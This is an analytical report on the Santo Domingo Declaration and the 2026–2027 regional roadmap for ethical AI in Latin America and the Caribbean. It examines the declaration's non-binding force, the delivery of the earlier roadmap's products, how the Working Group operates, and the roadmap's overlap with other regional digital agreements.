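# The Santo Domingo Declaration and the 2026–2027 roadmap for ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean

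## What the countries agreed in Santo Domingo

The Santo Domingo Declaration is a non-binding statement on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers and senior officials from about 20 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean approved it at a summit in the Dominican Republic on 25–26 June 2026. They also approved a roadmap for 2026–2027, which lists joint work to carry out over 12 months. The summit was the third in a series on AI ethics in the region. Globethics, in *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), names three conveners: UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean; and OGTIC, the Dominican government's office for information and communication technologies.

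The agreement dates from June. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) appeared on 6 July. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, added the agreement to its database of AI policies on 31 July.

A later text has nearly the same name. Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *La República Dominicana será sede de la IX Reunión Ministerial* (2026) announced a meeting on digital government in Santo Domingo for 1–2 October, with authorities from 20 countries. At its close, more than 20 countries approved a "Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo", according to Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026). This declaration comes from a different series of meetings, but it shares the AI text's city, year and rough number of countries, so a search in Spanish for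 the AI text can easily turn up the wrong one.

### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

The series of summits began in Santiago, Chile, on 23–24 October 2023. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the governments set up a Working Group, chose Chile to lead it and promised that each country would name an official or agency as its focal point. They also asked the group to prepare the way for an intergovernmental AI council for the region. At the second summit, in Montevideo on 3–4 October 2024, ministers approved the first roadmap, with eleven products, and handed the leadership to Uruguay. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), they called the Working Group a space for permanent dialogue and didn't mention a council. The OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo text doesn't mention one either. The plan for a council seems to have stalled, and a permanent Working Group now serves in its place.

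Ministers also decided in Montevideo to hold the summit every year, but the next one was late. Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates of the third summit as 2–3 October 2025, and it took place almost nine months after that. The first roadmap covered the 12 months from October 2024, so the region spent much of a year with an expired plan and no successor. In Santo Domingo, governments again promised annual summits, but the earlier delay is a reason to treat the date of the next one as provisional.

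Colombia hosted a separate meeting in Cartagena on 8–9 August 2024, between the first two summits. Seventeen countries took part and issued the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), which covers how to build AI industries and research, as well as education and governance. Most of its commitments are to exchange knowledge and good practice. The ministers acknowledged the process that had started in Santiago and expected the Montevideo summit to consolidate their efforts, but the Cartagena commitments are not part of either roadmap.

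### The declaration and the roadmap

The full texts of the Santo Domingo Declaration and the 2026–2027 roadmap are hard to find, and UNESCO, CAF and OGTIC may not have posted them. The fullest account is a summary by OECD analysts, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). According to that summary, governments used the declaration to credit the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments for governing AI, and they presented the new one as a move from planning to implementation. They also made the Working Group a permanent body that coordinates and monitors the work. The Dominican Republic took over the group's presidency for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

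The roadmap has five lines of action:

1. governance and regulation
2. talent and the future of work
3. protecting vulnerable groups
4. the environment, including sustainability and climate change
5. infrastructure

These are the same five areas as in 2024, apart from small changes of wording, so the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) is the best available guide to what each one covers. In that roadmap, governance and regulation includes both rules for AI and safeguards against harms such as disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Talent means teaching the general public to use AI and preparing workers whose jobs it may change. Vulnerable groups include women, children, older people and others whom a biased system may harm. On the environment, governments want to use AI for purposes such as disaster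 preparedness and to limit the electricity and water it consumes. Infrastructure means computing capacity and the data used to train AI systems.

Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics for Latin America from its Montevideo office, explained this range of topics to SciDev.Net. The region is among the most unequal in the world, and Burbano argues that AI can widen or narrow the gaps depending on how governments manage it. AI adoption often outpaces public institutions' capacity to regulate it, which Burbano believes leaves women, Afro-Caribbean and indigenous communities, informal workers and children most exposed.

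Governments promised specific products under the five lines of action. The table lists those named in the OECD's summary. The summary does not link the products to lines of action, so the second column is inferred from where governments placed similar work in 2024.

| Product promised for 2026–2027 | Likely line of action |
|---|---|
| Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) | Governance and regulation |
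| Playbook for responding rapidly to disinformation incidents | Governance and regulation |
| Open online course on bringing a gender perspective into work on AI | Vulnerable groups, or talent |
| Regional standard for data infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out uses of data) | Infrastructure |

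The expert group has drawn most of the attention. It is meant to include technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations. It replaces, or at least builds on, the first roadmap's plan for a working subgroup of national institutions.

This list is probably incomplete. The OECD presents it as outputs that the roadmap includes, and none of them clearly belongs to the environmental line. In 2024 every line had at least two products. Either the new roadmap has environmental products that the summary omits, or governments kept the environmental line without promising anything concrete under it. The latter would be a serious gap, because the same summary lists AI's environmental impact among the challenges the roadmap is meant to address. The number of courses is also unclear, though this matters less. SciDev.Net mentions an open course on AI skills and, separately, training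 on gender perspectives in public policy, while the OECD lists a single course on gender and AI. These may be two products, or one that the two sources describe differently.

The public accounts leave out details needed to carry out the roadmap: the total number of products, who leads each, when each is due and who pays. The start date of the 12 months is also unclear. If they run from the summit, they end in late June 2027. The full text may lack some of these details too. In the first roadmap, governments approved short descriptions of the products and left the milestones and the map of participants for later. They also noted that one product, on data governance, would take longer than 12 months. OGTIC, the host's agency and an organiser of the summit, is the obvious place to ask for the current documents.

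Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Republic in Uruguay who did not attend the summit, welcomed the agreement but told SciDev.Net that it lacks the word "sovereignty". By this Lecumberry means using knowledge that comes from the region and serves it. In Montevideo two years earlier, ministers had called their roadmap an instrument to strengthen "the digital sovereignty of our region". The idea was also present around the June summit. Globethics, an ethics organisation, worked with UNESCO and OGTIC on a side event where civil society and academics prepared a regional position for a United Nations meeting in Geneva. During that process, Adriana Baravalle of Universidad Austral argued that countries without sovereignty over their data and infrastructure stay subordinate in the global digital economy. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza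 de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that, a little over four months after the summit, governments in the wider Ibero-American community launched an AI alliance with digital sovereignty as a stated aim. If Lecumberry is right about the June text, the omission looks more like a result of drafting than a change of policy, and a regional standard for data infrastructure would serve much the same end.

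### How many countries

Reports of the June summit differ on the number of countries, sometimes within one article. The SciDev.Net article gives "20 countries" in its summary and "more than 20" in the body, and names none of them. Fernández (2026), in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*, wrote on the opening day that more than 20 countries were debating the future of AI. That figure counts the countries attending, before any had approved anything. The OECD gives no figure. An official list of the countries that attended, or of those that endorsed the declaration, is as hard to find as the declaration's text.

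The number of countries at the previous summit, in Montevideo, is also uncertain. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reports that 20 countries attended. The OECD's database page for the *Declaración de Santiago* lists 15: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. The OECD writes that the countries "include" these, so the list may be partial. Reporters may also differ on whether to count Curaçao, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, as a country.

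The set of countries also changes from meeting to meeting. Of the 17 that took part in Cartagena, 12 are among the 15 listed for Montevideo eight weeks later. Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Guyana and Suriname are only on the Cartagena list, while El Salvador, Jamaica and Mexico are only on the Montevideo list. Neither list can therefore replace the missing 2026 list.

SciDev.Net once describes the delegates as coming from countries "in Latin America", which is too narrow. The host is a Caribbean state, and Cuba, Curaçao and Jamaica were in Montevideo. No readily available public record shows which other Caribbean governments came in June 2026. If the true number of countries in the agreement is near 20, a third or more of the 33 sovereign states in Latin America and the Caribbean were not part of it.

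Countries can attend a meeting without fully endorsing its declaration, as happened at two recent meetings in the region. Cuba took part in the Cartagena summit but entered a reservation, recorded in a footnote, to one paragraph of the declaration, objecting that it named organisations that do not represent all the countries of the region. When Ibero-American ministers adopted their Madrid Declaration in November 2026, Argentina and Paraguay went further and dissociated themselves from the declaration itself. Diario Libre described the result as broad consensus without unanimity.

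No public account of the Santo Domingo summit mentions a reservation or a dissociation. This is weak evidence that there were none, since news reports and summaries could easily omit a footnote like Cuba's. Until an official list appears, it is only safe to say that about 20 countries took part. Any claim that a particular government endorsed the declaration needs separate confirmation from that government or the Working Group.

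### Legal force and the UNESCO Recommendation

A treaty creates legal duties because states consent to be bound by it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A ministerial declaration normally records shared intentions without creating legal duties. States can make a binding agreement under almost any title, but the wording must show that they meant to bind themselves.

The best evidence of whether the Santo Domingo Declaration is binding is the wording of the two texts it builds on. In the *Declaration of Montevideo*, ministers emphasised "the power of each country to establish its policies according to its interests". They approved the first roadmap as a means of strengthening dialogue and building capacity, and described its challenges as guidelines for public policy. Their firmest commitment was to continue working on those challenges. In the *Declaración de Santiago*, the governments'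 only agreement about new laws was to begin analysing whether they needed any. Neither text has a ratification procedure, a date of entry into force, a penalty or a body to settle disputes. States that intend to bind one another usually include at least some of these.

The OECD writes that countries "commit" to a 12-month horizon under the new roadmap, but in this kind of text the commitment is political. A government that approved the declaration has no legal duty under it to pass an AI law, send a specialist to the expert group, follow the playbook, adopt the data standard or spend any money. If it does none of these things, the likely consequence is some embarrassment at the next summit.

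The texts can still have practical effects. Governments wrote the first roadmap partly to guide technical support from UNESCO and CAF, and in Montevideo they recorded the two organisations' offer of technical and financial assistance. Work included in the roadmap has a better claim on that help than work outside it. The agreement will therefore probably have the most effect on work that UNESCO staff and CAF funds can complete, such as a course or a study, and the least on work that depends on a national parliament or finance ministry.

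All three summits rest on the UNESCO Recommendation, a global standard on the ethics of AI that the organisation's member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values, principles and areas of policy for the whole life of an AI system, from design to use, and the OECD classes its implementation as voluntary. In Santiago the governments welcomed it as an important point of reference and took over its principles, among them:

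- proportionality and the avoidance of harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability, meaning that people can find out how a system reached its result
- responsibility and accountability

They also committed to taking account of two tools that UNESCO developed from the Recommendation. The readiness assessment (RAM) is used to diagnose how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, and the Ethical Impact Assessment is used to examine the effects of AI systems. In Montevideo, ministers expressed interest in carrying out the readiness assessment in every country of the region, which would allow a regional diagnosis.

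The Recommendation remains voluntary even though the Santo Domingo Declaration, which is also non-binding, refers to it. It gives governments a shared vocabulary and a common way to measure themselves, which is useful when about 20 administrations with very different resources try to work on one list of products. Human rights treaties, however, bind the states that have ratified them whatever a summit decides, and the governments in Santiago affirmed that the rights and duties that apply offline apply equally in the digital environment. A government that used AI to discriminate unlawfully could not defend itself by pointing out that the Declaration is voluntary.

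Each country has to act under its own law to turn the rest into enforceable rules. Fernández reported that on the first day of the summit, the Dominican government, which hosted it, said it would approve by decree within days a code of ethics for how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. Unlike the declaration, such a decree can bind Dominican agencies.

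## Checking what the first roadmap delivered

The best evidence on whether governments will carry out a non-binding plan is what they did with the last one. The two plans are comparable because the first roadmap had the same lines of action, time horizon and supporting organisations as the new one. Its text is public, so anyone can check its eleven products one by one.

None of the first roadmap's eleven products has been confirmed so far, and six still need a separate search. There is no basis yet for calling the roadmap a success, and too little evidence to call it a failure.

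### What governments promised in 2024

According to the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025*, the countries in the Working Group chose the products through consultation, after considering whether each was feasible, whether technical assistance was available and whether the timing was right. This makes it harder to excuse a missing product by saying the plan was too ambitious.

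The 12 months ended in early October 2025. Governments named only one exception, the longer period for the data governance product, but they left room for others. The Working Group was to agree a timeline of no more than 12 months "unless otherwise agreed", and the Spanish text, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina* (2024), also allows for agreed exceptions. A study that came out in March 2026 could therefore have been late or have met an extended deadline, and only the timeline would show which.

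The delay to the third summit further complicates the assessment. As late as mid-September 2025, Dominican Today gave the original date, which would have let ministers review the results just as the 12 months ended. The participating countries had unanimously chosen the Dominican Republic as host a year earlier, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), so the delay was not due to the lack of a host. Because ministers did not meet until June 2026, the Working Group had more than 20 months in practice. It is fairest to use October 2025 to judge whether a product was on time and June 2026 to judge whether it was ready before governments approved a new list.

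In the table, "not found" means that one web search in Spanish turned up no publication with a stated link to the first roadmap. "Not checked" means that no separate search was made for that product. The last column gives the closest product in the public accounts of the 2026–2027 roadmap.

| Product in the first roadmap | What governments promised | Delivery | Closest product for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
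| 1.1 Governance models and evolution of regulations | A map of the region's AI rules, how they are changing and how countries govern AI | Not found | None named |
| 1.2 Methodology for regulatory proposals | A method for designing AI rules and supervising compliance, plus annual progress reports | Not found | None named |
| 1.3 Coordination mechanism on disinformation | A working subgroup of national institutions | Not checked | Expert group |
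| 2.1 Framework for AI literacy | A reference framework of skills for use in national strategies | Not checked | Possibly an open course on AI skills |
| 2.2 Workshops for leaders and decision makers | A training plan and a cycle of workshops for governments | Not checked | None named |
| 3.1 Women in AI | A regional space for dialogue and a practical guide on gender for policymakers | Not found | Open online course on gender and AI |
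| 3.2 Racism and discrimination in public security | A regional study of bias and of AI applications in public security | Not found | None named |
| 4.1 Disaster risk and environmental protection | A practical guide for governments on using AI | Not checked | None named |
| 4.2 Environmental risks of AI | A study of water, electricity and emissions, and of ways to limit the harm | Not checked | None named |
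| 5.1 Demand for high-performance computing | A regional study of demand, shared use and financing | Not found | Studies and workshops on infrastructure |
| 5.2 Data governance for training algorithms | Guidelines for national policies, over more than 12 months | Not checked | Data infrastructure standard; work on data sandboxes |

A document that the searches did not find may still exist. The searches did not cover the publication libraries of UNESCO and CAF, where a study they paid for is most likely to be. A product may also have a different title from the one in the roadmap, or exist only as a draft shared among the focal points. Two of the eleven products, the subgroup on disinformation and the workshops for leaders, are activities and may never have led to a publication. The evidence for them would be minutes, an agenda or a list of participants.

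### How to complete the check

The first roadmap describes its products in enough detail to tell a finished one from a partial one. The computing study, for example, had to cover current and potential demand, existing regional initiatives, the conditions for sharing computing centres, and ways to pay for them. A report that only counted the region's supercomputers would be a partial result. The regulatory methodology had three parts: the method, help from UNESCO and CAF for countries that wanted to apply it, and annual reports on how countries were using tools such as UNESCO's readiness assessment. If only the method exists, governments have delivered one of the three parts.

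The annual reports should be among the easiest items to check because a rough baseline exists. Muñoz (2024) listed 12 countries and Curaçao in *Inteligencia artificial* as having applied the readiness assessment by November 2024. A first annual report would presumably show whether that number had grown and what governments had done with the results.

The Working Group's own reviews would be more useful than any web search. Governments gave the group the task of following up on the products every six months and presenting the results at the next summit. That schedule implies two reviews by October 2025 and a third by the following spring. In the *Declaration of Montevideo*, ministers thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to keep supporting the group as its technical secretary, so both organisations probably have copies of the reviews. Uruguay led the group during this period, and its digital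 government agency, AGESIC, helped to organise the Montevideo summit. A focal point who wants to know what happened can ask AGESIC, UNESCO or CAF for the agreed timeline, the six-monthly reviews and any extensions.

If no reviews of the first roadmap exist, that would be an important finding, because the same Working Group now has to monitor the 2026–2027 roadmap. The group's permanent status will not help much if it did not monitor the first one.

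Governments also promised to publicize every initiative under the first roadmap and to publish the region's AI policies in UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, an online collection. A guide for policymakers is of little use to officials who cannot find it, so if the missing products turn up on an internal server, governments would have done the work without achieving most of its purpose.

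### Similar work by other organisations

Universities, development banks and UN agencies publish a great deal on AI in the region, and some of it closely resembles the missing products. For example, Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a project at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, has a database of AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean. The database covers much of what governments described in 2024 for the map of AI rules, but it is an academic project with no evident link to the Working Group. The project's researchers also draw on a 2026 UNESCO policy brief, which comes from the right organisation but is about lawmakers worldwide.

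The regulatory methodology is a similar case. In Montevideo, governments had promised a practical method for designing rules and supervising compliance with them. The Inter-American Development Bank, which is separate from CAF, published *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* as part of its own AI programme. The study is less practical than the promised method, and the bank describes it as a non-prescriptive, neutral basis for member countries to consider their options.

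On training, UNESCO has an agreement with CENIA, Chile's AI centre, to develop courses and educational resources for groups that include the general public and policymakers, according to Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards*. UNESCO's involvement makes this work more likely than most to be connected with the roadmap, but courses are not the framework of skills that governments promised. SELA's *La gobernanza ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2025) records a course on the ethical governance of AI that the Latin American and Caribbean Economic System (SELA) ran on 22–23 May 2025. The course fell within the first roadmap's 12 months and its subject fits the workshops for leaders, but a different organisation ran it, so it is not evidence that the workshops took place.

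The roadmap listed a practical guide to including gender at every stage of public policy, and there are two near matches. *Gender Bias in AI* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), came out on 29 September 2025, days before the deadline, but it is a working paper on risks and opportunities. An entry in the policy database of the OECD (2025) describes a guide with a decision tree to help developers and buyers of AI systems identify and prevent gender bias. That guide is practical, but it deals with AI systems rather than policymaking, and it appears to be a national project.

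UNDP's *Los Retos de la Gobernanza Digital en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) could also be mistaken for the disinformation subgroup's work. It reports on a regional dialogue that covered democratic integrity, digital violence and cybersecurity, and it ends with its own roadmap, including regional actions and a time horizon. Someone searching for a Latin American digital roadmap could easily take it for a product of the AI ethics summits. A volume from CIESPAL, a communication research centre in Ecuador, mentions work on AI, climate action and disinformation together. It relates to two lines of action but doesn't clearly match a product in either.

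The closest work to the study of environmental risks that governments asked for is a report on sustainability and data centres in the *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial* (ILIA, 2025). ILIA is a yearly comparison of countries by CENIA and CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region. Data centres account for much of AI's water and electricity use, so the report may contain part of what governments wanted, although ILIA has a different purpose.

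On 25 September 2026, SCALAC, a regional network for advanced computing, listed a "2025 HPC Infrastructure Report" (HPC is high-performance computing). That was almost a year after the roadmap's deadline and three months after the Santo Domingo summit. The title also suggests a survey of existing machines rather than of demand. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, describes a project that aims to promote shared high-performance computing between Europe and Latin America, with SCALAC and CENIA among its partners. The project addresses one of the questions in the 2024 study through practical cooperation, whether or not anyone completed the study.

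None of these works should count as a delivered product without confirmation from the Working Group, UNESCO or CAF, but they are still useful. An official who needs a map of AI laws this month can start from the Colombian database, and whoever writes the new course on gender can start from the UNDP paper. The gaps left by missing roadmap products may therefore be smaller in practice than they look in the table. The study on racism in public security is an exception because none of these works appears to cover that subject.

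### Which new products continue old ones

When a product in the new roadmap resembles one in the first, governments may have finished the first stage and be starting the second, or they may have left the first stage unfinished and reworded the promise. The difference affects the schedule, because a team that inherits nothing has to complete both stages in 12 months.

The two roadmaps are easiest to compare on disinformation. In 2024 governments planned a subgroup of national institutions to exchange good practices and develop common initiatives, especially around elections. The new group will instead consist of experts who monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop practical tools, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. The new group is a sensible next step if the subgroup met and found that it lacked expertise. If the subgroup never met, governments have replaced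 a body they could not convene with one that is easier to assemble but has less authority to act. Neither that article nor the OECD's summary mentions the subgroup, which is slight evidence that it never met, because governments tend to mention an existing body when they build on it.

None of the eleven products corresponds to the playbook. The subgroup's "common initiatives" could have included something similar, but governments did not promise it, so there is no earlier failure to count against the playbook. Whether it gets written may depend on the expert group, which is the obvious body to write it.

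The course on gender could build on the 2024 guide and use it as the main text. Both aim to help people include gender in their work, and the guide was meant for officials who make digital policy. If the guide exists, the course team mostly has to teach and translate it. If not, the team has to write the content first. Without enough content, the free online course could easily launch on time but would teach people little.

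The pattern in infrastructure is mixed. The 2024 recommendations on data governance were always going to take more than 12 months, so it is no sign of failure if the work continues. A regional standard would also go further than guidelines, because it would set out common specifications that different countries can apply. The computing study is more worrying. A finished study of demand and financing should lead to a decision, such as whether to share a computing centre and who would pay for it. Governments have instead promised workshops and more studies. These may cover new questions, such as data sandboxes, but this pair looks the most like a repeated promise.

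The roadmaps also overlap, less visibly, on regulation. Burbano, the UNESCO official, told SciDev.Net that the new roadmap should produce practical tools for governments to design and evaluate rules for AI. The 2024 methodology had a similar purpose. UNESCO and CAF may have finished it and now want to extend it, or it may not be finished yet.

Several older products have no named successor: the map of AI rules, the workshops for leaders, the study on racism in public security and both environmental products. This is normal for a finished study, but if a study is unfinished, it means that governments dropped the promise without saying so. The annual reports on the readiness assessment should continue regardless, because governments meant them to recur. The full text of the new roadmap may resolve some of these cases.

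### From planning to implementation

In 2024, governments gave the first roadmap a 12-month "implementation horizon", with subgroups, milestones and regular follow-up. They did not describe it at the time as a planning stage, so the contrast they later drew between planning and implementation, as the OECD summarises it, is less sharp than it sounds.

The kinds of product on each list lend some support to the claim. Nine of the eleven products in 2024 centred on a document: a map, a method, a framework, two guides, three studies and a set of guidelines. The products named for 2026–2027 include a group of people, a guide for use during incidents, a course and a technical standard. These are easier for officials to use directly than a regional study. But a standard remains only a document until an agency adopts it, and the new list still includes studies.

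The claim also implies that the planning is complete, and the missing record matters most here. Governments wanted the map of AI rules to inform "the next actions in the subsequent roadmaps", so the 2026–2027 text should show signs of it. A reference to the map, or a product that clearly responds to its findings, would be good evidence that one stage led to the other. If there was no map, governments chose their new priorities without the evidence they had said they needed.

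The declaration's praise for the first roadmap does not fill this gap. The praise is for progress on regional instruments for AI governance, which could mean only an unfinished draft, and it does not cover training, discrimination, the environment or computing. The governments were also judging their own work.

Burbano proposes a stricter test, saying that the most important indicator for UNESCO is how many countries turn the commitments into public policies, not how many documents the process produces. By this standard, the first roadmap could have delivered all eleven products and still achieved little. The framework for AI literacy, for instance, would count once a government had built it into a national strategy. Neither the OECD nor SciDev.Net reports how many countries have taken such a step because of the first roadmap.

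The transition to implementation therefore reasonably describes what governments intend, but there is no public evidence yet that they have made it. Muñoz, who was the Colombian government's first chief information officer, identified the main difficulty a month after the Montevideo summit. In Muñoz's view, the region differs from international models less in its ethical principles than in its institutions and its capacity to carry things out, and it lacks specialised bodies to supervise AI and enforce rules. None of the products named for 2026–2027 would create such a body.

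## Running the process alongside other regional agreements

No new supervisory body is planned, so the Working Group has to carry out the 2026–2027 roadmap. Its members are officials with other duties at home. Between October and December 2026, governments in the region approved three more agreements on digital policy and AI, which also take up the time of many of the same officials.

### How the Working Group operates

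The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* contains the most detailed public description of the group's methods. The new roadmap may differ in places, but nothing in the available accounts suggests an entirely different method.

The work starts with the focal points, who set the priorities for the first roadmap in 2024. The group can then form subgroups for the lines of action, so that interested countries can work on a subject without waiting for the rest. Under the 2024 wording, subgroups "will be proposed", so a line of action may have none if nobody volunteers. Next, the countries agree a timeline with each product's scope, intermediate milestones and participants. If the group still reviews progress every six months and counts from the June summit, its first review is due in late December 2026 and its second in late June 2027, when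 the 12 months probably end. The December review is more useful because there is still time to change course. Focal points can prepare for it by asking who leads each product, who pays for it, and what has to be ready by March.

The rule for updating the roadmap seems to have changed. In 2024, only ministers at the annual summit were to update it. According to the OECD, the Working Group now has the task of periodically updating the outputs. This may let officials replace an output that isn't working without waiting for a summit, which matters when summits come late. But because the group both monitors and edits the outputs, it could also quietly drop any it hasn't finished. The group could prevent this by publishing the date and reason for every change.

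The group's terms of reference are hard to find. In the *Declaration of Montevideo*, ministers asked the group to write them and left the procedural details to Uruguay. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell how the group takes decisions, how often it meets or what happens when a country stops sending anyone. A new focal point should ask for them first, and if they don't exist, the group could usefully write them at its next meeting.

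### The Dominican presidency

So far, the host of each summit, most recently the Dominican Republic, has led the group until the next one. The leader is therefore a government that has just negotiated the plan and wants it to succeed. The role also carries some prestige. In a June 2025 resolution about an invitation to two Uruguayan officials, Uruguay's presidency cited the country's leadership of the group and the importance of remaining a regional reference point in AI.

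One late summit delays everything else. Uruguay's turn lasted more than 20 months because no successor could take over until ministers met. The countries at least chose the next host before leaving Montevideo. Neither the OECD nor SciDev.Net names a host for the fourth summit. If no government has offered to host by early 2027, a summit in the middle of that year is unlikely.

OGTIC probably runs the presidency from day to day. Its leadership has changed since the Dominican Republic won the right to host. Dominican Today reported at the time that Bartolomé Pujals represented the agency in Montevideo, but Globethics' programme for a June 2026 side event, *Fortaleciendo las voces de la sociedad civil de América Latina* (2026), lists Edgar Batista as director general. Such changes are normal in government, but they do more damage in a group with few public records, because much of the knowledge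 of its history may leave with a departing official.

The Dominican Republic is well placed to connect the roadmap to other regional work. It hosted the October meeting on digital government, and it presides over the UN commission ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish) until 2028, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *República Dominicana asume presidencia de la Cepal hasta 2028* (2026). ECLAC coordinates the region's digital agenda. But the foreign minister, Víctor Bisonó, leads the country's work at ECLAC, while Batista spoke for OGTIC at the October meeting, so the connection will help only if the two offices coordinate.

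### Money and staff

The budget and staff numbers for the 2026–2027 roadmap are not public. The 2024 texts record an offer by UNESCO and CAF to act as secretariat and help with funding, but give no sums, posts or payment schedule. After the June summit, UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) described the result as a stronger "regional cooperation architecture", but it is still unclear who pays for it.

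This doesn't prove the process is short of money, since CAF is a development bank and could easily afford a study or a course. Whether the funding is ongoing matters more. A single grant can pay for a course, but an expert group needs someone to convene it, translate its work and maintain its monitoring tools after the first year. If funding is available only for individual products, the course will probably appear, but the group may meet only once or twice.

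Depending on UNESCO and CAF also affects the order of work, because products that fit one of their current programmes are easier to fund. Governments could reduce this dependence without much cash. One could lend an analyst to the expert group for six months, another could translate the playbook into English or Portuguese, and a third could host the online course. The Working Group would need to record these offers in the timeline, with names and dates, or they are likely to lapse when a minister changes.

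### Promises from Montevideo that governments made again

The commitments to a permanent Working Group and annual summits in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* largely repeat those made in Montevideo. Ministers there had already called the group a space for permanent dialogue and promised to meet every year, but the next summit was more than 20 months later.

The group's change is mostly one of status. The OECD now describes it as a permanent coordination body, which sounds firmer than a space for dialogue, but it already had to coordinate the first roadmap in 2024. The earlier delay arose because the 2024 texts provided no fallback date, substitute host or rule for extending the roadmap when the year ran out, not because the word "annual" was too weak.

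The group could adopt two simple rules, either of which would do more for continuity than a third promise to meet every year. If a host can't organise a summit in time, ministers could approve a list of products in a two-hour online meeting. Each roadmap could also stay in force until ministers replace it, which would have avoided the gap after October 2025.

### The other agreements of 2026

The October meeting in Santo Domingo was both the ninth ministerial meeting on digital government in the Americas and the 20th annual meeting of Red GEALC, a network of the region's e-government authorities, according to Acento's *República Dominicana impulsa una nueva etapa de transformación digital* (2026). The Organization of American States (OAS) and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) took part. Acento's *Más de 20 países acuerdan impulsar la transformación digital desde Santo Domingo* (2026)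 lists the resulting declaration's aims as interoperability (the ability of government systems to exchange data), digital identity across borders, and public digital infrastructure.

A month later, ministers from the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, launched an AI alliance in Madrid. Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes three areas of work. Members plan a shared data space in which each country decides what to share and on what terms. They also want to develop language models for Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, and to match existing computing capacity with the people who need it. Membership is voluntary, but each member must participate actively and make a public contribution in money or in kind. El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía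 digital y cultural* (2026) reports that the ministers also adopted the Madrid Declaration, which sets out 13 priorities for AI.

The last and broadest agreement was eLAC2028, a digital and AI agenda with 36 objectives. Governments meeting in São Paulo adopted it on 2 December, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) puts the number of countries at 24 and reports that Brazil has taken over the chair.

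| Agreement | Members | Subject | Secretariat | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santo Domingo Declaration and 2026–2027 roadmap (June) | About 20 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean; no public list | Ethics of AI, in five lines of action | UNESCO and CAF, under the 2024 arrangement | Working Group reviews and an annual summit |
| Digital-government declaration (October) | More than 20 countries of the Americas | Interoperability, digital identity, public digital infrastructure | Unclear from press reports; the OAS and IDB took part | Later ministerial meetings and Red GEALC's annual meeting |
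| Ibero-American AI Alliance (November) | Open to all Ibero-American states; Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement | Data, language models, computing | Unclear from press reports; the Ibero-American Secretary General helped to launch it | A common governance model will regulate contributions |
| eLAC2028 (December) | 24 countries | 36 objectives on AI infrastructure and on economic and social change | ECLAC | Regular ministerial conference; ECLAC reports on progress |

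### Where the agreements overlap

The regional agreements overlap most on data. The 2026–2027 roadmap includes plans for a regional standard for data infrastructure. The October declaration covers data exchange between governments, and the Ibero-American alliance plans its own data space. At the Madrid meeting, the ministers also validated two sets of non-binding standards, one on data protection and one on identification and interoperability in digital public services. An official specifying a new government database could soon have four regional texts to consult. The team that writes the roadmap's standard should therefore start from the Madrid documents and add only what they lack. It would still need to consult Caribbean states such as Jamaica, which are not part of the Ibero-American community and had no say in the Madrid documents.

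ECLAC may already have done part of the work on computing and skills. The five documents it presented in São Paulo include a study of high-performance computing in Latin America, with opportunities for cooperation, and a guide to applying a regional framework of digital skills. These are similar to two products of the first roadmap, whose delivery nobody has confirmed. They don't count as delivery of those products, but commissioning similar work before reading them would be wasteful.

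A third ECLAC document is a model for the Working Group. It tracks progress on the eLAC2026 agenda and sets out a basis for the next one, eLAC2028, and governments could read it before they approved the new agenda. The equivalent for the AI ethics process would be a report, published before the June summit, on the first roadmap's eleven products, but no such report is easy to find.

The roadmap's main addition to the other three agreements is its work on disinformation. None of the press reports on those agreements presents disinformation as a main subject, although it may be among eLAC2028's 36 objectives. If the group's staff time is limited, the expert group and the playbook would be a better use of it than another study of infrastructure.

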